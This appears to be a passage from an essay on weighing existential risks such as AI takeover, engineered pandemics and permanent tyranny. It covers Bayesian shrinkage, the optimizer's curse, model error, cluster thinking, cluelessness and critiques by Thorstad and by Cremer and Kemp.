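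Many participants did not read the definition that way. One deliberately ignored it, and Tremlett considered changing it during the week so that a takeover by worthless AI would count as extinction. Such a takeover already falls under Surviving in MacAskill's own model. But if an AI's future is worth 10–30% of a human one, as Greenblatt estimates, and a human future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, the AI's future is worth 1–3% of the best feasible one. That is above the 0.1-point threshold, so the takeover would count as poor Flourishing.

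Greenblatt showed how much this matters in a comment on Tremlett's announcement. He thought reducing the risk of misaligned AI takeover was a good use of additional people, but couldn't tell which side of the debate that put him on. Among the outcomes themselves, he would rather lose humans but keep other primates than lose all life on Earth. He would also rather lose all life on Earth than have a misaligned AI take over, because he thinks aliens have about a 50% chance of settling most of the space and would share more of his values than the AI. He would prefer the takeover to a lifeless Earth only if there were no aliens.

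Some participants objected to choosing between survival and flourishing. The forum user jackva argued that few projects predictably help with one goal and not the other, and that debating the trade-off in public could alienate potential allies. Another commenter compared AI takeover to a serious car crash, which is bad both because it may kill you and because it may leave you worse off if you live. A project that helps with both goals doesn't need to be classified under either, because its two gains can be added. In MacAskill's example, raising Surviving from 80% to 81% and Flourishing from 10% to 10.5% gains about half a percentage point, and four fifths of that comes from Flourishing.

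## The case for and against relying on rough multipliers

Comparing projects that address different risks requires multipliers that describe events nobody has observed. Any choice between risks implies such multipliers, even if they are never written down. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. Suppose a donor accepts both figures and believes that a dollar would cut either risk by the same percentage. If they give to nuclear security, they are acting as if a nuclear existential catastrophe were at least 30 times as bad as one caused by an engineered pandemic.

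Ranking risks by probability alone implicitly gives them all the same multiplier. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) note in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that probability is all anyone needs to know if every threat is equally severe. They also argue that people can't set priorities, or trade one risk against another, without numbers. Someone deciding whether to fund research that could help make both vaccines and weapons faces such a trade.

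Other people can check a multiplier that someone has written down. Harling's reader could spot the tenfold slip in his asteroid figure because Harling had published the calculation.

Several arguments for explicit estimates come from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and a leading critic of taking such estimates literally. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he wrote that the organisation's cost-effectiveness calculations had probably been more useful for making staff clarify and debate their views than for showing which charities were most cost-effective. Breaking a decision into steps lets other people question each one, and it counteracts scope insensitivity, the tendency to care hardly more about a huge harm than a small one. Karnofsky admitted that he had at first resisted some arguments about which global catastrophic risks were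 most worrying, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He later found that their supporters had researched them more thoroughly than he had thought.

Rough numbers can be enough to rank two risks when the gap between their scores is large. Suppose the estimated ratio between two scores has an error with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two thirds of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth. With no other evidence, a risk that leads by 5%, as the takeover leads the pandemic in the example of three invented risks, has a 51% chance of truly scoring higher. The chance is 84% for a tenfold lead and 98% for a hundredfold lead.

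### Why a high estimate is probably too high

Those percentages are based on the estimate alone. Karnofsky argues in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011) that people nearly always have other relevant evidence. He compares a new restaurant whose three online reviews average 5 stars with an older one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. The older restaurant is probably better, because most restaurants are not perfect and three reviews are weak evidence that the new one is.

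BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, builds this reasoning into its scores. It gives every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

In Bayesian statistics, what someone believes before seeing an estimate is called the prior. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate is an average of the two, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

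corrected estimate = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

Suppose a calculation suggests that one risk matters 10 times as much as another. On a scale of orders of magnitude, equality is 0 and a factor of 10 is 1. The error has a standard deviation of 1, so its variance is 1. The prior is that the risks matter equally, with a standard deviation of half an order, so its variance is 0.25. The corrected estimate is

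(0 / 0.25 + 1 / 1) / (1 / 0.25 + 1 / 1) = 1 / 5 = 0.2

and 10^0.2 is about 1.6. A tenfold difference has shrunk to a factor of 1.6, and the chance that the first risk really matters more has fallen from 84% to 67%.

The 1.6 is the median ratio of the first risk to the second. The average ratio is about 2.7, but the average of the reverse ratio is also above 1, at about 1.07. Averaging therefore ranks each risk above the other, as in the two-envelope problem, so the median is the safer summary.

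The table shows how far the same tenfold estimate shrinks with other priors and errors.

| Spread of the prior | Error of half an order | Error of one order |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of an order | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Half an order | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| One order | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Two orders | 8.7 | 6.3 |

Shrinking two estimates can also reverse their ranking if one is more reliable than the other. Suppose risk A seems 10 times as important as a reference risk, with an error of one order of magnitude, and risk B seems 4 times as important, with an error of a quarter of an order. With the half-order prior, A's multiplier shrinks to 1.6 and B's only to 3.0, so B ranks higher. The correction therefore favours familiar risks over speculative ones.

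Someone has to choose the prior, and that choice can determine the answer. Karnofsky notes that BeerAdvocate gives no formal reason for adding ten average reviews rather than one or a hundred. He recalls that its rankings changed dramatically when the site reduced that number.

A reader, David Barry, gave an example about charities. He took an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumed that this figure describes a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but for about $260 if they span only one. GiveWell and its critics could therefore agree on the $100 estimate and still disagree about whether to donate.

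For existential risks, a prior of equality isn't neutral, because it assumes that catastrophes are about equally bad, which is the assumption multipliers are meant to replace. Someone who already thought the second risk mattered three times as much as the first would still put it ahead by a factor of 1.5 after the same tenfold estimate in the first risk's favour.

Karnofsky concluded that people can rarely justify a formal prior for charity, and he preferred to present an intuition openly as an intuition. He rejected the shortcut of claiming a prior so weak that estimates need no adjustment. He also rejected cutting an estimate by a percentage that seems cautious, because this ignores how unreliable the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior.

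Toby Ord agreed in the comments that estimates should move towards a prior. If someone scores 150 on one IQ test, he wrote, we should expect a lower score on the next. But he thought Karnofsky had treated two separate questions as one, namely whether to choose the option with the highest expected value and how to calculate that value. In his view, adjusting towards a prior is part of calculating expected value properly and gives no reason to abandon the calculation.

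Their deeper disagreement concerns extreme claims. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error as large as X itself. The formula then gives a corrected value of

X / (X² + 1)

which is about 0.1 if X is 10 and about 0.0001 if X is 10,000. The more extravagant the claim, the less it counts. This would dispose of the worry that a small chance of a tyranny 10,000 times as bad as the baseline is good could dominate the ranking. Ord replied that normal distributions are wrong for such cases. They treat extreme values as practically impossible, so the formula dismisses huge claims because of an assumption that their supporters don't share.

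### The winner's estimate

Choosing the top option from a list creates a further bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. This is because an option is more likely to come top if its value has been overestimated.

In Smith and Winkler's illustration, three options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. If three risks mattered equally and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the top one would typically look about 7 times as important as it is. With ten risks, it would look about 35 times as important. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007)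 replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the finding that the top estimate overstates the true value by less when the true values are further apart.

The curse doesn't change the ranking if all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, because shrinking them all by the same proportion preserves their order. It matters when some estimates are much less reliable than others, or when a donor compares the top risk with something not on the list, such as malaria prevention.

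*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler's paper and a closely related one published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from a group of similar cases. A company that has completed hundreds of projects can see how much their results vary, but existential catastrophes have no such record, so somebody has to guess the variation.

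Giving up numbers would not remove the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019), which criticises the Bayesian remedy, observes that an informal choice between charities also involves uncertainty, possible bias and a process like optimisation. A donor who funds whatever feels most important is also picking the highest of several unreliable estimates, but nobody can see how large the errors might be.

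### The chance that the model is wrong

Shrinkage corrects for noise in an estimate. It doesn't supply a consideration that the model left out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report on a risk gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

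P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

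An argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, because its model misrepresents the situation or because someone miscalculates. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

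The same correction works for a multiplier:

m = P(A) × m from the model + P(not A) × m if the model is wrong

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the best guess for m is 0.5. A modelled multiplier of 0.64 then barely changes, to 0.63, but one of 0.01 rises to 0.059, nearly six times as high. Multipliers close to 0 come from arguments that a later species or aliens would replace almost everything humanity would have achieved, and these multipliers most need a second, independent argument. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%.

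### Thorstad's three omissions

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines what some influential calculations left out. The journal *Ethics* published a later version in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

Bostrom calculates that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this calculation refers to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about 2 in a million. This seemingly tiny reduction in total risk therefore requires almost perfect safety in every century, and people today control only the next few.

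Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological extinction by 1%. In one of their models, the programme costs $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. If humanity faces a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000. If, in addition, the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $60,000 to $3.1 million. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

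He also criticises estimates that assume humanity will fill whatever space is available. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the worldwide rate settles at 1.66 children per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. MacAskill's illustration of a long future on Earth has 5 × 10¹⁶ future people.

Like a high background risk, a smaller future population does not change how extinction risks rank against each other, but it makes disasters that humanity survives more important relative to extinction. If a war killed 5 billion people, the deaths would equal one ten-millionth of MacAskill's figure for the future population, but one-sixth of it if only 30 billion people remain to be born.

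A dwindling human population could also affect the multiplier for AI takeover. Thorstad notes that digital minds programmed to value expansion may be much more likely than humans to fill the available space. If human numbers would dwindle anyway while an AI civilisation grew to use ten times the resources humans would, its duration share would be 10. A quality ratio of only 0.1 would then reduce the multiplier to 0.

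In a forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord objected that Thorstad had found debatable modelling assumptions, not mistakes. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so very low extinction rates occur in nature. Even a 1 in 400 chance that humanity lasts as long would justify an expected future of more than a million years, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Ord thought Thorstad could have made a better criticism by questioning whether expected value is the right guide when so much of it comes from an unlikely, extreme outcome.

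In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) also argues that the corrections are too small to matter. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever make extinction nearly impossible, and only a 10% chance that nothing else would wipe it out first. Together these reduce the value of preventing extinction today by a factor of 100, which is trivial if the future could contain 10⁵² lives. A commenter replied that the case for reducing risk then depends on a further assumption, that some powerful technology could remove all other risks if people used it well. Many people who accept the simpler argument would reject that assumption.

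Both replies defend the claim that the stakes are enormous. They have less force against Thorstad's more general point that if analysts overlooked three important factors, they have probably overlooked others.

### One long argument or several short ones

Karnofsky responds to missing factors by avoiding dependence on any single model. In a 2014 GiveWell essay, he contrasts sequence thinking with cluster thinking. A sequence thinker breaks a decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess on each and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of any that is very uncertain, however large the numbers it produces.

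Karnofsky's example of a fragile chain is Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson listed ten conditions and gave each a probability of 50–80%, so the chance that all ten hold is between about 0.1% and 11%. If the true probability of just one condition is 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson forgot a condition that unlikely, this estimate is far too high. Karnofsky adds that such errors usually make unconventional plans look better than they are, because people more often forget what could go wrong than what could go right.

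Karnofsky would therefore give a very uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising. This risks giving too little weight to an argument that is right. He accepts that risk, and even thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, since new ideas often come from following a strange argument to its end. He would use sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final decision.

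This criticism applies less to most multipliers than to the astronomical figures it was aimed at. A multiplier between 0.5 and 1 can change a score by a factor of at most two, so limiting its influence would rarely change anything. The limit would affect multipliers very close to 0 and those for tyrannies whose harm has no upper bound.

Cluster thinking could also settle near ties. In the three-risk example, the takeover outscores the pandemic by 5% on the total view. But the pandemic is more likely and scores almost twice as high on the view that counts only people now alive, so a cluster thinker would probably put it first. However, these perspectives are not independent, because they all use the same guessed probabilities. They also leave out the track record of similar decisions, which Karnofsky would count as a separate perspective.

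### When no single number seems justified

The arguments about shrinkage and model error both depend on people eventually being able to settle on a best estimate, which some philosophers doubt. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about an action's distant effects. Helping an old lady across the road might lead, through a long chain of accidents, to the birth of a dictator, but not helping her might do the same, and the two stories are equally plausible. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless because the possibilities cancel out.

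Complex cluelessness arises when we have reasons to expect one option's unpredictable effects to be better than another's and reasons to expect them to be worse, but no clear way to weigh those reasons. The quality ratio for an alien civilisation is an example. Human compassion suggests that aliens would do worse than humanity, while humanity's record of factory farming and genocide suggests that they might do better. These considerations aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

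Imprecise probabilities are one way to represent this kind of ignorance. If all anyone knows about a coin is that its chance of landing heads is between 5% and 95%, a person might keep the whole range rather than settle on 50%. Under a common decision rule, one option then ranks above another only if its expected value is higher at every probability in the range.

The table applies this rule to the three invented risks. The probabilities, r and d are unchanged, but each q is now a range.

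| | Range of q | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent tyranny | −1 to 0 | 0.020 to 0.040 |
| AI takeover | 0 to 0.3 | 0.021 to 0.030 |
| Pandemic extinction | 0.5 to 1 | 0.022 to 0.031 |

If the three quality ratios can vary separately, the risks' ranges of scores overlap, so no risk ranks above any other. This differs from a tie, because raising the pandemic's probability from 4% to 4.1% would break a tie but would still leave its range overlapping with the others.

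Two risks can sometimes be ranked even when the ranges of their scores overlap, because the same judgement may affect several inputs. Someone who thinks human values are special will give low quality ratios to both the AI systems and the later species, and someone who doesn't will give high ratios to both. If the two ratios move together from the bottom of their ranges to the top, the takeover's score falls from 0.030 to 0.021 and the pandemic's falls from 0.031 to 0.022. The pandemic stays ahead by 0.001 throughout, even though the ranges of scores overlap almost completely.

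A ranking can also hold despite rough multipliers when the gap between the risks is large. With Ord's probabilities of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, the same ranges of q give scores of 0.070 to 0.100 for AI and 0.017 to 0.023 for the pandemic. AI ranks first throughout these ranges, but it would not if the range of q for the AI systems included Barnett's estimate of about 1.

Critics of imprecise probabilities think people should always settle on a number. In *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a forum thread about a philosopher who develops Greaves's worry, a commenter argued that even someone with a very wide range has an average estimate, and that the averages will differ from one problem to another. The commenter added that reasoning similar to Mogensen's would leave people clueless about their own interests, yet they still make plans. *Solving the moral cluelessness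 problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* proposes representing all the competing considerations, and the links between them, in one distribution. Greaves herself concedes that estimating everything and picking the best option may turn out to be correct.

These replies show that anyone can produce a number, but not that the number deserves any trust. If two careful people could defend a q of 0 and a q of 0.3 equally well, the midpoint of 0.15 is a convenient compromise, and a ranking that holds only near 0.15 results from choosing it.

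### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Anyone who gives q a range is still assuming that the list of possible outcomes is complete. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that it never is, because people can't conceive of many of the ways the future might go and so can't assign them probabilities or values. The paper also argues that people can't assume the unknown effects cancel, or trust that their intuitions have already accounted for them accurately enough. DiGiovanni extends expected value to include unknown outcomes and represents it as a range. These ranges are so wide that someone who cares impartially about all consequences can't say whether one strategy is better than another.

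To see what this does to a multiplier, suppose there is a 20% chance that the aftermath of an AI takeover fits none of the descriptions anyone has considered, and that such an aftermath could have a q anywhere between −1 and 2. The multiplier is then

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × (1 − q)

which lies between 0.52 and 1.12. The takeover's score is between 0.016 and 0.034, too wide a range to separate it from the pandemic or the tyranny.

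With Ord's probabilities, the AI takeover would still score at least 0.052, while a pandemic with the same allowance for unknown outcomes would score at most 0.027. AI would lose its clear lead only if unimagined futures after a takeover could be more than about three times as good as the baseline. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can defend such limits. DiGiovanni thinks the evidence is too weak to support them, and people have repeatedly discovered reasons why an apparently good plan was bad.

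DiGiovanni's later summary, also called *Cluelessness*, invites critics to say which premise they reject. One premise is that people can prefer an action on impartial grounds only if they expect that idealised versions of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would find it better. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* replies that people might form that expectation without working through the consequences themselves, much as patients trust that a specialist would choose a particular treatment. But patients can look at how earlier treatments turned out, whereas nobody can observe how actions affect the far future.

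It is also hard to say how much understanding is enough. People can't foresee most of the effects of their choice of career either, but few would conclude that all careers are equally defensible. DiGiovanni's argument applies to the sum of all consequences for everyone over all time. It is much weaker against a ranking of catastrophes by their effects on people alive today, because that ranking depends on far fewer unknowns.

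### Who chooses the numbers

Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that a small and unusual group has chosen most of the inputs. They say the study of existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines the belief that the distant future matters most with total utilitarianism and transhumanism, which sees value in humans becoming something more than human. Few people hold all three views. In one survey Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and total utilitarians are a smaller group within that. Researchers in the field cluster around Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, and very rich donors fund much of their work.

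Abstract definitions can hide these commitments. Under Bostrom's definition, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. A definition based on lost expected value leads to the same result if the baseline includes settling the galaxy, although it sounds more neutral.

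The sustainable society's multiplier depends on a moral assumption, which enters through the duration share. If value depends on the total resources a civilisation uses, the multiplier is close to 1, as it is for Tonn's blissful but Earthbound community. If value depends only on how long a decent society lasts, the duration share could be 1 and the multiplier 0.

Cremer and Kemp concede that openly stated values are easier to reject or balance than hidden ones. This supports writing multipliers down, provided the author also states what the baseline contains and which moral view produced each q. It doesn't support publishing a single final ranking, because readers then can't replace the values they reject.

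Better labels would do less to answer their complaint about narrow expertise. They argue that the field treats risks as a list of separate hazards and asks whether each could kill everyone, whereas weak institutions and other disasters help real disasters spread. Suppose climate change, by weakening governments and health systems, were responsible for a tenth of Ord's 3% risk from engineered pandemics. That contribution of 0.3 percentage points would be three times the 0.1% he gives for climate change itself, but a table with one row per hazard would count it under pandemics.

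A ranking can also encourage dangerous remedies. Cremer and Kemp give the example of Bostrom's suggestion that preventing some technological catastrophes might require surveillance of everyone. An authoritarian government could take over such a system, so a policy that lowers one risk could raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

Cremer and Kemp recommend keeping the ethics of extinction separate from the scientific study of what might cause it, and giving ordinary people more say through surveys and public deliberation. Multipliers already allow part of that separation, since r is mainly a factual question and q is largely a moral one. But public opinion may not give a stable value for q. In the early surveys they cite, people's views about adding future lives, and how far those people agreed with researchers, depended on the context and the wording of the questions.

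Beard and colleagues recommend estimating the factual inputs with structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. They describe a dispute in which two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that experiments on influenza viruses would start a pandemic, and got answers more than seven orders of magnitude apart. A structured process could have made each side defend its inputs to the other. The results would still depend on who took part, which was a weakness of the survey that Denkenberger and colleagues used.
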